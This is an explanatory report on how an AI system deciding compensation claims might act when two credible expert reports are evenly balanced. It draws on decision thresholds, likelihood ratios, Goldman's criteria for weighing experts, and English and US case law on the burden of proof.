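# How AI decision-makers should act when credible expert evidence is evenly balanced

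## Two sound expert reports, one decision

Expert evidence is evenly balanced when, once examined, it supports two opposite answers about equally. Courts and benefit agencies have long had to decide such cases, and lawyers, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that assess or decide claims face the same problem. A system may find no fault in either of two expert reports and still have to give an answer that somebody will act on. What it should do then depends partly on the evidence and partly on the harm that each possible mistake would do.

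This report uses one example throughout. A worker with a chronic lung disease claims compensation from a fund that pays when work caused the disease. Two qualified physicians have read the same file. One concludes that workplace dust caused the disease, and the other concludes that smoking did. Both reports are careful and fit the test results, and nothing else in the file favours either. An AI system must decide whether to award the worker 100 units of money.

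### Why sound experts disagree

Expert evidence in real claims can be almost evenly balanced. In *Gunderson v. United States Department of Labor* (2010), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, reviewed the claim of Terry Gunderson, who had worked in coal mines for more than thirty years and had smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day from 1962 to 1996. He sought federal benefits for miners disabled by dust disease. Six X-ray reports found pneumoconiosis, the disease caused by inhaling mineral dust, but five X-ray reports and a CT scan did not. Three physicians supported his claim and two supported the employer's position. The administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside a government agency, considered all the physicians extremely well qualified, called their reports "evenly balanced" and denied the claim.

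The appeals court sent the case back for a fuller explanation. After two further rounds, the agency awarded the benefits. The Tenth Circuit upheld the award in *Blue Mountain Energy v. Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs* (2015), remarking that the final decision rested on a more rigorous analysis of the same experts' reports. The original finding that the evidence was evenly balanced reflected the limits of the first analysis at least as much as the medical evidence itself.

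The medical evidence leaves physicians room to differ over such files. *Impact of coal mine dust exposure and cigarette smoking on lung disease* discusses autopsy evidence that dust and smoke have additive effects on emphysema, so the same lung damage is compatible with more than one explanation. *Challenges in Diagnosing Occupational Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* reports that attribution is fairly simple when a patient has had only one harmful exposure, but hard when an exposed worker also smokes, which is common in clinical practice. The same article reports that most countries respond by excluding smokers from compensation for the occupational form of the disease.

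Physicians also differ about what an X-ray shows. In *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis*, Moyo, Chuturgoon and colleagues (2026) compared how three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, independently read 576 chest X-rays of gold miners in Zimbabwe. The specialists' agreement on whether a film was consistent with pneumoconiosis had a kappa of 0.522, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement chance alone would produce. For the mildest grade of disease, kappa between pairs of readers was only 0.091 to 0.216, but agreement was much better on clear films and on advanced disease. Judgments about a claimant's remaining ability to work seem no more consistent. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* cites a review of 23 studies from 12 countries that found low to fair reproducibility.

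These figures show that competent experts often disagree, but they don't measure how often that disagreement leaves the evidence evenly balanced.

### Balanced, missing and weak evidence

The likelihood ratio is a standard way to express how evenly evidence is balanced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* defines it as the probability of the evidence if one side's account is true, divided by its probability if the other side's account is true. A ratio above one supports the first account, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of exactly one doesn't change how likely it is.

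Suppose the first physician's report is four times as probable if work caused the disease as if it did not, and the second physician's report is four times as probable if work did not cause it. The likelihood ratios are 4 and 1/4. If neither physician relied on the other, the ratios can be multiplied, which gives 1. The evidence is evenly balanced because the two reports together leave the probability that work caused the disease unchanged, although either report alone would change it.

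Missing evidence is a different problem from balanced evidence. Perhaps nobody measured the dust at the workplace, or the file lacks the scan that would distinguish the two diagnoses. The AI may again be unable to choose, but here somebody can obtain the measurement or the scan. If the AI treats the gap as a tie, it settles a question that one more document might have answered.

Evidence can also be weak on both sides. If each physician had written three lines after a telephone call, the ratios might be 1.1 and 1/1.1, which also multiply to 1. The combined ratio is therefore the same for two weak reports as for two strong ones. An old objection to probability in law is similar. Because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one, a low probability for the claim means a high probability for its denial, even if the only evidence is a rumour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy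 gives the usual reply, which is to measure the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio and keep it apart from the final probability. A rumour with a ratio barely above one is weak support for the claim and no support for its denial.

Some conflicts between experts are about values or definitions. Two physicians might agree that dust did a fifth of the damage but disagree on whether that is enough to say that work "caused" the disease. No further test would settle this, so somebody with authority has to define the word, as the US rules on miners' benefits do when they count a lung disease that dust exposure has "substantially aggravated". For the worker's claim, we assume that the fund has already defined "caused" and that the physicians disagree about the facts.

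Two reports that cancel leave the claim as probable as it was before anyone read them. If 30 per cent of claims from workers with this exposure and smoking history are sound, the probability after both reports is still 0.3, not 0.5. The example also assumes that the probability is 0.5 once the AI has counted everything, including background rates.

### Balance and weight

The balance of evidence is how far it favours one answer over the other, and its weight is how much of it there is. Keynes distinguished the two in a chapter first published in 1921 and included in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always increases the weight, because it supplies "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* gives the example of a forecast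 of calm weather, which lowers the probability of wind tomorrow but also adds to the evidence on which that probability rests.

*Apples and Oranges* (Kaye 1987) gives the example of someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times, sees six heads and estimates the chance of heads at 0.6. After a million tosses and 600,000 heads, the estimate is still 0.6, but only the second estimate deserves much confidence.

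The worker's claim might have a probability of 0.5 based on two short letters, or based on twenty full reports and a tissue sample. One more scan could easily raise the first probability to 0.8 but would probably change the second very little. The weight of the evidence, meaning how much of it there is, therefore directly affects whether the decision-maker should look for more. People disagree about whether it should also affect the verdict.

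Those who think the amount of evidence should matter can point to the well-known Blue Bus hypothetical. A bus injures a woman who cannot identify it, and the only evidence is that one company runs 80 per cent of the buses in town. Many people would not hold the company liable on that figure alone, even though it puts the probability well above one half. The law professor Neil Cohen proposed that a claimant should win only if a whole confidence interval around the probability, a band that narrows as data accumulate, lies above the required level. Kaye called the proposal incoherent. He argued that a 95 per cent confidence interval describes how often a procedure would capture the true value over many repetitions, not anyone's degree of belief about the case in hand. He preferred to ask why the evidence is thin. On his approach, the decision-maker may hold the gap against a party that could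 easily have produced more evidence and has no excuse. His criticism of the statistics is convincing, but it leaves open what to do when the evidence is thin and nobody is to blame, as is likely for a worker whose employer closed years ago.

### Terms for the decision

The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before the decision-maker may accept it. Ordinary civil cases in common-law countries use the preponderance of the evidence, which legal probabilists read as a probability above 0.5. They put "clear and convincing evidence" at perhaps 0.75 to 0.8 and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 0.95, though courts seldom attach numbers.

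The standard of proof sets how much proof is enough, and the burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the claim falls short of that standard, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Under the New Jersey Courts' *General Provisions for Standard Charge* (1998), a model instruction for civil juries, a party must show that an allegation is more likely true than not, and if the evidence is equally balanced, the party with the burden loses. This kind of burden is one form of default, an outcome fixed in advance for cases that the evidence does not settle.

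A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If such a system assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of 200 claims, about 100 of them will be correct. Calibration is measured across many cases, so it reveals little about any one of them. A system that assigned 0.5 to every claim, in a pool where half the claims are correct, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which ones are correct.

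An AI decision-maker abstains when it gives no decision on the question it was asked. Selective prediction, a branch of machine learning, studies systems that may abstain, and a system's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. Some institutions also authorise a non-directional verdict, such as "conflicting" or "not enough evidence", which favours neither side. An AI defers when it passes the decision to a named human or another system. After a deferral, somebody else owes the worker an answer. If the AI abstains and nobody else is due to decide, he gets no money, just as if it had refused him.

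### When to grant the award

The loss from wrongly granting the award, A, may differ from the loss from wrongly refusing it, B. Let p be the probability that work caused the disease.

If the AI grants, it errs when work did not cause the disease. That has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of granting is (1 − p) × A. If it refuses, it errs when work did cause the disease, and the expected cost of refusing is p × B. Granting is the cheaper course when

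(1 − p) × A < p × B

and rearranging gives the rule

grant when p > A / (A + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both does not change it. The table applies the rule to the worker, whose claim stands at 0.5.

| Cost of wrongly granting | Cost of wrongly refusing | Threshold | Decision at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | open |
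| 100 | 200 | 0.33 | grant |
| 100 | 300 | 0.25 | grant |
| 300 | 100 | 0.75 | refuse |
| 900 | 100 | 0.90 | refuse |

In the third row, the expected loss is 50 for granting and 150 for refusing, so the decision is still easy even though the physicians disagree as much as before.

"Cost" here means the difference in value between the wrong outcome and the right one in the same circumstances. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives the general threshold using a separate value for each of the four possible results of a trial: a true or false finding of guilt, and a true or false finding of not guilty. The short formula follows when the two correct results are equally good. Critics of that formula object that a correct conviction might be worth more or less than a correct acquittal. Measuring each error against the correct result it displaced meets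 this objection, but it requires valuing all four results.

The two possible errors in the worker's case look equal in money alone, since the fund either wrongly pays 100 units or wrongly withholds them. Kaye treats the civil standard this way, reasoning that "more probable than not" minimises the expected loss when mistaken findings for the plaintiff and for the defendant cause equal losses. A threshold of 0.5 also minimises the expected number of errors, whatever the mix of cases. But a sick worker without income may lose much more from a wrong refusal than the fund loses from a wrong payment. The reverse could hold for some schemes, for instance if wrong payments exhaust a small fund on which others depend. The formula doesn't determine how large these losses are, so someone has to supply values for them.

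An AI that ignores how bad each kind of error would be still makes a choice about it. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014), on software that predicts which defendants will miss a hearing, describes a cut-off of 0.50 as a widespread default that implicitly treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the people responsible think one error is twice as bad as the other, the cut-off should be about 0.33 or 0.67, depending on which error is worse. An AI that grants compensation claims it considers more than 50% likely to be valid, and refuses the rest, treats refusing a sick worker's valid claim as no worse than paying an invalid one, whether or not anyone intended it.

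One objection to a threshold below one half is that the AI would pay claims that are probably unfounded. At 0.25, for example, it would pay a claim that stands at 0.3. Günther regards the equivalent result as a serious defect in a theory of criminal verdicts, and his own theory rules it out because a false conviction, unlike a false acquittal, inflicts undeserved punishment. (On his illustrative figures for murder, the threshold is 10/11, about 0.91.) That reasoning has much less force for a compensation fund, which suffers a loss but no punishment when it pays wrongly. The objection also does not apply to a claim at exactly 0.5, which is as likely to be sound as not.

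The dispute about weight also matters here. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the probability of the worker's claim is 0.5. Under the simple rule, the worker wins however little evidence there is. Under a rule like Cohen's, the whole plausible range must lie above the threshold, so he wins if the range is 0.45 to 0.55 but loses if it is 0.2 to 0.8. When the threshold is 0.5, the two rules hardly differ for him, because a range centred on 0.5 can never lie wholly above it.

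The calculation gives guidance except when the probability exactly equals the threshold. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) includes a theorem showing that, at the threshold, either verdict maximises the expected score of a juror who gains a fixed score for accepting a truth and loses a fixed score for accepting a falsehood. Günther addresses the same case in a footnote and stipulates that the judge should then find the defendant not guilty.

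In practice, an AI knows a probability only to within a range. If the probability that the worker's claim is correct lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the choice is open only when the threshold also falls in that range. With the cost of a wrong grant at 100, the cost of a wrong refusal must then be between about 82 and 122. At 130, the threshold drops to 0.43, and the AI should grant the claim at any probability in the range. Evenly balanced evidence therefore leaves the choice open only when the costs of the two errors are also about equal. A third option, such as human review, adds another cost to the comparison. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), for example, an AI's answer goes to review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it would prevent.

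### Five views

There are five main views of what the AI should do in the cases that remain open and in those where nobody has settled the error costs. The first is that it should keep weighing the experts, because closer study of their reasons and track records will usually show that one deserves more belief. The second is that it should abstain and state that the evidence does not support a decision either way. The third is that it should defer by handing the claim to a particular person or system with the authority or knowledge to decide. The fourth is that it should apply the burden of proof, as courts commonly do, and rule against the party to whom the rules assigned that burden in advance. The fifth is that it should draw lots or divide the award, giving the worker either an even chance of 100 units or a certain 50.

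## The view that the decision-maker should keep weighing the experts

People who hold this view think that most apparent ties disappear with more work. In Terry Gunderson's claim for miners' benefits, for example, closer analysis of the same experts' reports eventually turned a supposed tie into an award. An exact tie is also fragile, because the two reports in the worker's claim cancel only if they are equally strong. If the first physician's report has a likelihood ratio of 5 rather than 4, and the second report's is still 1/4, the probability that work caused the disease rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. That is enough to grant the award when the two possible errors are equally bad.

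More work is also worth most when the evidence is tied. Suppose each error means a loss of 100 and the probability is 0.5, so deciding now has an expected loss of 50 either way. A further scan would point to dust or to smoking, with a likelihood ratio of 4 or 1/4, and move the probability to 0.8 or 0.2. The AI would follow the scan and its expected loss would fall to 20, so the scan is worth buying at any price below 30. If the probability had started at 0.9, the same scan would be worth nothing, because the AI would grant the award whatever the result.

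The decision-maker can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. A document that could move the probability only to 0.55 or 0.45 would save 5, and a sick worker may lose more than that while he waits for it. The case for more work is strongest when the file contains little evidence, or when nobody has yet compared the reports point by point.

### Five sources of evidence about experts

The decision-maker can weigh the experts without repeating their work. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two rival experts more than the other without becoming an expert. His "novice" either has no opinions about the subject or isn't confident enough in them to use them against an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might still have: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the two experts'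 competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can check some parts of an expert's argument directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if judging its truth takes expertise, and exoteric if it does not. The claim that a shadow on the worker's scan is typical of dust disease is esoteric, while a claim about how many years he smoked is exoteric. If the second physician assumed forty years of smoking and the file shows fifteen, someone without medical training can see that the physician's conclusion is weaker.

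How the experts respond to each other can also count as evidence. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every point her opponent makes, while the opponent never answers hers. A novice who cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct can still infer, though not conclusively, that the first expert knows more about the question. In the worker's claim, the AI could send each physician the other's report and ask for a reply. If one explains why smoking alone would not produce this scan and the other has no answer, the AI has at least some reason to favor the first physician's view.

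Judges already weigh experts partly on signs that a non-specialist can notice. In the High Court's *Carl Nash v Volkswagen Financial Services (UK) Limited* (2023), two experts disagreed about why a recently bought car had caught fire on a driveway. John Dabek, an automotive engineer, wrote that the fire must have come from a defect in the car. Stephen Tompsett thought a passer-by's discarded cigarette was the most likely cause. When the Recorder, a part-time judge, questioned Dabek, he retreated from "must" to "more than probable". The Recorder, who needed no knowledge of engineering to notice this change, counted it against him, and the High Court accepted that it was central to his evidence. The change did not settle what caused the fire, though, and the Recorder dismissed the claim because the buyer had not proved a defect.

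Goldman is more doubtful about the speed and smoothness of an expert's answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He credits the legal scholar Scott Brewer with the point that demeanour is an especially poor guide when people pay well for it, as litigants do. An AI that reads only written reports can make the same mistake by preferring the one with better prose.

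Credentials often fail to tell two experts apart, as they did in Gunderson's case, because the parties choose experts who have them. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among experts, in which the certifying body vouches that someone has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. If the same medical board certified both physicians, their certificates therefore do little to show which of them is right about the worker. A narrower question may help more, such as which of them regularly reads chest films for dust disease.

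Evidence about experts' interests is often easier for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses with non-profit sponsors, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This gives a novice with no other evidence a reason to trust the non-profit studies more, though it does not prove that the company-funded studies were wrong, since companies might choose to fund studies of their better drugs. If the second physician earns most of his income from reports for employers and the first has no comparable tie to claimants, the AI has a similar reason to favour the first. Often both experts have such ties. Goldman adds that a whole discipline can share a bias, which is much harder for an outsider to detect.

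Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of the expert's past answers without sharing the expert's knowledge, because a question that only experts can answer now may be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people can predict the date of an eclipse, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the prediction was correct. Similarly, a car owner who cannot diagnose a fault can see whether the mechanic's repair worked.

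Goldman concedes that jurors cannot look up a witness's past performance. But a compensation fund that has kept its old files could compare what each physician wrote about earlier claimants with what a later biopsy or autopsy found. The comparison would work well for checking whether physicians correctly identified dust disease, but less well for checking their views on what caused the damage, because even an autopsy may leave doubt about how much was due to dust and how much to smoke. The fund would also have to avoid scoring physicians by how often it had accepted their opinions, since that would measure their agreement with the fund rather than their accuracy.

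### Why counting experts can mislead

Counting how many other experts agree with each side seems like the simplest way to break a tie. Suppose the AI finds opinions on the worker's file from five more physicians. Four agree with the first physician that dust caused the disease, and one agrees with the second that smoking did, which makes the total five to two.

Goldman shows that the count means little until the AI knows how the experts reached their opinions. He writes the combined strength of two agreeing experts, X and Y, as a product. In words, it is

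When experts X and Y agree, the likelihood ratio of their combined opinions is the likelihood ratio of X's opinion multiplied by the chance that Y agrees with X if X is right, divided by the chance that Y agrees with X if X is wrong.

If Y copies X without thinking, the chance that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong. The fraction comparing the two chances is also 1, so Y's opinion adds no evidence to X's. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

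The table applies this to the seven physicians. Each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4 (or 1/4) when a physician forms it alone. The two who blame smoking worked separately, and the prior probability was 0.5.

| How the four extra physicians came to blame dust | Combined ratio | Probability that work caused the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Each studied the file without seeing the first report | 64 | 0.98 |
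| Each read the first report and checked it (90% would agree if it was right, 60% if it was wrong) | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| Each adopted the first report unread | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The same five-to-two split can therefore support an award, leave the claim close to a tie or justify a refusal. In the bottom row, the five experts in the majority count as only one opinion, against two on the other side.

Goldman accepts that the number of experts on one side can be substantial evidence when nearly all experts agree and each had some chance of catching the others' mistakes, as may be true of scientists who criticise one another's work. He thinks close splits are much more common, and in those the smaller group can have the better evidence if its members are more reliable or more independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice may presume experts are independent unless there is evidence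 against it. Goldman replied that people in one field very commonly share teachers and other influences, even when neither has directly persuaded the other. This seems right for the worker's case, since two lung specialists who learned to read films from the same teacher could make the same mistake without ever having met.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he denies that a non-independent opinion generally adds nothing, which is the principle behind Goldman's argument. He holds that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples meant to make the principle intuitive are unconvincing.

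The principle can fail when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose the first physician is equally likely to be a strong diagnostician, who is right 80 per cent of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. Her report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. A colleague who knows nothing about the worker copies her conclusion. If he would copy a strong diagnostician with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.3, his choice raises the probability that she is strong from 0.5 to 0.75, and the likelihood ratio of her report rises to about 2.6.

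Goldman's formula gives the same result, because on these assumptions the colleague is more likely to agree with the first physician when she is right. The mistake is to assume that someone who copies an answer blindly must also have chosen blindly whom to copy. Correcting this mistake still does not justify simply counting experts. However many colleagues copy the first physician, they can only show that she is a strong diagnostician, so they cannot raise the ratio for her report above 4, the ratio for a physician known to be strong. If they joined her because the worker's lawyer recruited them, they may not raise it at all.

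### False balance

Equal numbers can also mislead. Giving two positions equal room can suggest that experts are evenly split when they are not, a problem known as false balance. People usually complain about it in news reports that set one scientist against one dissenter, but legal disputes can create the same impression because each side brings an expert who supports it. If ninety of a hundred lung specialists would blame smoking after reading the worker's file, the worker's lawyer needs to find only one of the other ten, and the AI will then see one report on each side.

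The way a party selects its expert also affects how strong the report is as evidence. Suppose the lawyer may consult ten physicians and submit only a favourable opinion. Each physician independently blames dust with probability 0.8 if dust was the cause and 0.2 if it was not. The lawyer is almost certain to find a supporter if dust was the cause, but he still finds one with probability 0.89 if it was not. A favourable report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, rather than the 4 it would have if he had consulted only one physician. If the employer searched in the same way, the two reports still cancel, but each is weak evidence that the AI could easily mistake for strong evidence. The reasoning in a report may be stronger evidence than the fact that someone was willing to write it.

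An AI that suspects false balance can ask how each party chose its expert and how many others it consulted. It can also ask the fund to send the file to specialists neither party picked. These steps are a small burden compared with a wrong decision, and they address a weakness that rereading the two reports would not reveal.

It is also a mistake to assume that the profession as a whole agrees with one of the two reports. Specialists may agree that both dust and smoking damage the lungs but disagree about a particular patient. The X-ray readers in Zimbabwe barely agreed on films showing the mildest grade of disease, so in such a case one expert on each side may fairly represent the profession.

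### Is a layperson's choice between experts arbitrary?

In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), Brewer argues that judges and jurors without scientific training can choose only arbitrarily between competing scientific experts. They cannot assess the science itself, general rules of good reasoning are not enough to settle a technical dispute, and demeanour is unreliable. The experts' credentials often match, and where they differ, it takes expertise to know which ones matter. Brewer thinks this is a failure of justice as well as of knowledge, because the losing party is entitled to a decision made for good reasons. He calls this entitlement intellectual due process.

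Goldman was mainly answering another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in experts "blind", but Goldman's argument also applies to Brewer's view. A novice who lacks the expert's own reasons for a conclusion may still have reason to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. Even if the AI cannot judge whether the scan shows dust disease, it can know that one physician got the worker's job history wrong, or that his past readings have often disagreed with later biopsies. A choice based on facts like these is not arbitrary. *No Need to Toss a Coin*, a published reply to Brewer, reaches the same conclusion.

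The two sides then disagree about how strong a reason has to be. Evidence that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.55 is a reason, and it is enough for a decision when either error would be equally bad. Brewer's supporters could answer that a party who loses by such a margin has still not had the science judged by anyone able to judge it. They could also object that using Goldman's list well takes some of the knowledge that novices lack, such as the knowledge needed to tell when a rebuttal sounds relevant but misses the point. Goldman calls his conclusions "decidedly mixed" and describes the position of novices as often daunting. He shows that novices can make a justified choice in some cases, which is enough to refute the claim that they never can. But the view that most ties disappear with further weighing needs something closer to a demonstration that they can in most cases, which he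 does not provide.

Others would spare laypeople the choice by telling them to follow the expert community. American courts did something like this from 1923 to 1993, when the governing test admitted scientific testimony only if its basis had "gained general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of several factors. Those tests determine which experts a jury may hear. The law professor Edward Cheng has proposed going further and having the jury decide what the relevant experts believe, rather than whether they are right. A layperson can find out what a community believes more easily than they can judge its science, and doing so directly corrects false balance. The problem of independence remains, however, because a consensus among people who copied one another is weak evidence. In the worker's case, this approach would settle whether dust can cause the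 disease but not whether it caused his, because no community of experts has considered his file.

### An AI that knows the technical field

Brewer's objection applies to decision-makers who lack expertise, and an AI may have it. His preferred remedy was a decision-maker with both legal authority and scientific competence. Goldman likewise distinguishes novices judging experts from experts judging each other. A scientist can compare a colleague's answers with her own well-founded beliefs about the subject, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. An AI with real knowledge of lung disease could judge the two physicians the same way.

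Whether a system has that knowledge depends on what expertise is. Goldman distinguishes a strong and a weak sense. An expert in the strong sense has many true beliefs about the field's main questions and can apply them to new ones. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and what the leading researchers think of it, but may be wrong about the main questions. An AI that can summarise every study of dust and emphysema has shown weak expertise, but it would have to be right about new patients to show strong expertise.

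This makes the fund the novice, and the question is again one of track records. The fund's managers may be unable to follow the AI's medical reasoning, but they can test it on old files where a later biopsy settled the matter. If the AI performs well, Brewer's objection is much weaker. If nobody has run the test, the fund has as little basis for trusting the AI as a juror has for choosing between two physicians.

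Even an AI with proven expertise may not be able to break the tie. If it learned medicine from the same literature as one of the physicians, its agreement with that physician may partly reflect what they both read. Goldman's condition applies to the AI too, so its agreement counts only to the extent that it would have been less likely to agree if the physician had been wrong. Expertise also does not guarantee an answer, since the two physicians are experts who have read the same file and disagree.

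### *Stephens v Cannon*

In the English case *Stephens and Another v Cannon and Another* (2005), a decision-maker acted on worries like Brewer's. The Court of Appeal reviewed an assessment of damages by a master, a judicial officer who handles such matters. The master had two expert valuations of the same house and thought he could not prefer either, because he would be setting himself up as an expert and usurping the experts' role.

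Litigation Letter's *Burden of proof not the answer* describes a case in which the claimants agreed to sell land and buildings to the defendants for £600,000. The defendants undertook to get planning permission for a house, build it, sell it, and pay the claimants half of the sale proceeds above £1 million, less a deduction for the costs of sale. They got the permission but did not build or sell. The claimants won a judgment for damages, and the master had to decide what the unbuilt house would have been worth.

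One expert put the value at £1.9 million and the other at £1.5 million. Before selling costs, the claimants' half share was £450,000 on the higher figure and £250,000 on the lower, so the choice was worth up to £200,000 to them. The master reasoned that the claimants had to prove the higher figure and had failed. He therefore adopted the lower one, although he had found no reason to think it was closer to the truth.

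Published accounts differ on who instructed the expert who gave the higher figure. Litigation Letter attributes £1.9 million to the claimants' expert and £1.5 million to the defendants'. RICS's *Stephen John Stephens and Sheila Dilys Stephens v Charles Cannon* (2005), a summary from the surveyors' professional body, also attributes the higher figure to the sellers' surveyor and the lower to the buyers'. According to isurv's *Stephens v Cannon*, a note from an information service for surveyors, the £1.9 million came from a single joint expert, appointed by both sides, and one party then got permission to bring its own. This matters for Goldman's list because a jointly appointed expert has less reason to favour either side. If isurv is right, the master overlooked a possible reason to prefer the higher figure.

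The Court of Appeal allowed the claimants' appeal and sent the valuation back for a fresh decision. In its view, the master should have worked through "the specific issues between the experts", meaning how much each feature that one of them thought good or bad affected the property's value. If he had done that in the light of the other evidence, he might well have reached a conclusion. The court was asking him to break one large disagreement into smaller ones, some of which a layperson could resolve, rather than to value the house from scratch.

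Mr Justice Wilson set out the conditions under which a court may stop trying and decide by the burden of proof:

- The situation must be exceptional.
- It can arise over any type of disputed issue, as isurv's note records.
- The court must have striven to make a finding and be unable, reasonably, to make one.
- Others must be able to see that it tried and to understand why it failed. The parties need this to know why they won or lost, and an appeal court needs it to check that giving up was justified.
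- Occasionally the effort and the reasons will be obvious from the circumstances, but in most cases the judgment must explain them in some detail.

The AI could break down the disagreement between the worker's physicians in the same way. Their conclusions may rest on separate judgments about how much dust he inhaled, when his symptoms began and what the scan shows, and the AI could look for evidence on each. The job history might settle the amount of dust, and old medical notes might settle when the symptoms began. If the physicians then differ only about a faint mark on a scan, the AI can ask a third reader about that mark. A disagreement over value is easier to break down than one over cause, because each feature of a house adds or subtracts a sum of money and the answer may fall between the two figures, whereas work either did or did not cause the worker's disease under the fund's definition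 of "caused".

### How hard must the decision-maker try?

In *Verlander v Devon Waste Management and Another* (2007), Lord Justice Auld reduced the conditions to two propositions. A judge should resort to the burden of proof only after trying and failing to resolve the issue by evaluating the evidence. An appeal court should intervene only if the judge could reasonably have made a finding without relying on the burden of proof. Auld explained that by "exceptional" the Court of Appeal had meant only that the judge can do nothing but conclude that the claimant has not proved his case. The word could otherwise suggest that a judge who finds the evidence tied has probably done something wrong.

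The trial judge in *Verlander* found important parts of the evidence on both sides unsatisfactory, particularly the claimant's own. He considered whether he could rationally decide either way and concluded that he could not. The Court of Appeal upheld his use of the burden of proof and thought that more detailed analysis would have been unnecessary. *Verlander* therefore limits the duty to keep weighing, because it allows a judge who has plainly tried to decide between the two sides to stop without inventing a preference.

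Later courts have kept both halves of the rule. In *Constandas v Lysandrou* (2018), reported by Law Journals, the appeal court treated *Stephens*, as later refined, as the correct approach. Tanfield Chambers' *Eldersan Limited v Radan Covic*, a barristers' note on a 2020 tribunal case, still describes decisions on the burden of proof alone as "extremely rare". These cases don't show how often judges reach a real tie, so they support a duty to look hard more than the claim that looking hard nearly always succeeds.

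An AI could follow the same procedure. It would record each point on which the physicians differ, the evidence on that point, and its reason for deciding it or leaving it open. The worker could then see why he had won or lost, as Wilson required. But the record would be weaker proof of effort than a judge's reasons, because an AI can write long, careful reasons in seconds, whether or not they influenced the result. The fund would need a separate check, such as changing the worker's job history in a copy of the file and seeing whether the AI's finding about dust changes.

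## The view that the AI should abstain

Suppose the AI has compared the two physicians' reports point by point, asked for any missing documents and still found nothing that favours either side. Some people think it should then give no decision. They argue that the file doesn't show what caused the disease, so the AI would be claiming knowledge it lacks if it answered either way. Philosophers have defended suspending judgment on balanced evidence since antiquity. Engineers later reached a similar policy by comparing the harm of giving no decision with the harm of a likely mistake.

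### Suspending judgment

Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, wrote the fullest surviving account of the Pyrrhonian sceptics, a Greek school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, a Pyrrhonian sceptic could find an equal and opposing argument for every argument, which led to suspension of judgment and eventually to tranquillity. Translators call the equal weight of the two sides "equipollence". The same encyclopedia's *Ancient Skepticism* explains that the sceptics described themselves as investigators and aimed to affirm nothing until they had knowledge, so they did not give up on a question when they suspended judgment.

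The contemporary philosopher Richard Feldman reaches a similar conclusion without promising tranquillity. He holds that people should take the attitude towards a claim that fits their evidence, and that they should suspend judgment when the evidence is evenly balanced. On this view, the AI should believe neither that dust caused the worker's disease nor that smoking did.

The argument for abstaining applies only if the two sides are equally strong. Button argues in *Against Pyrrhonian Equipollence* that a sceptic cannot balance a compelling claim merely by pointing out that it might be mistaken. This matters for AI because a language model can write a plausible argument against almost any report. If the first physician had been the only one to examine the worker, and the AI had written its own rebuttal from general doubts about X-rays, the evidence would still favour her conclusion.

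### James's forced choice

The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, answered him in "The Will to Believe" (1896). According to Pepperdine University's *The Will to Believe*, James argued that people may choose to believe without sufficient evidence when the choice is living, momentous and forced. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe* explains that a choice is living if a person could seriously come to believe either hypothesis, and forced if they must take one or the other. Choosing whether to go out with or without an umbrella is not forced, since one can stay at home. James argued that when a choice is forced, leaving the question open is itself a decision that risks missing the truth.

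James thought scientists could usually wait, but he accepted that courts have to decide on the best evidence available at the time. The worker's claim resembles a court case, because on any given day the fund either has paid him or has not.

Feldman and James can both be right about the worker, because believing something is different from acting on it. James tied the two closely together, writing that willingness to act irrevocably "means belief" for practical purposes (reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*). But a fund can pay a claim with a probability of 0.5 without believing that dust caused the disease, for instance because wrongly refusing would do three times as much harm as wrongly paying. The ancient sceptics also had to act while suspending judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* lists the practical criteria of two leaders of Plato's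 Academy, which were what is reasonable for Arcesilaus and what is persuasive for Carneades.

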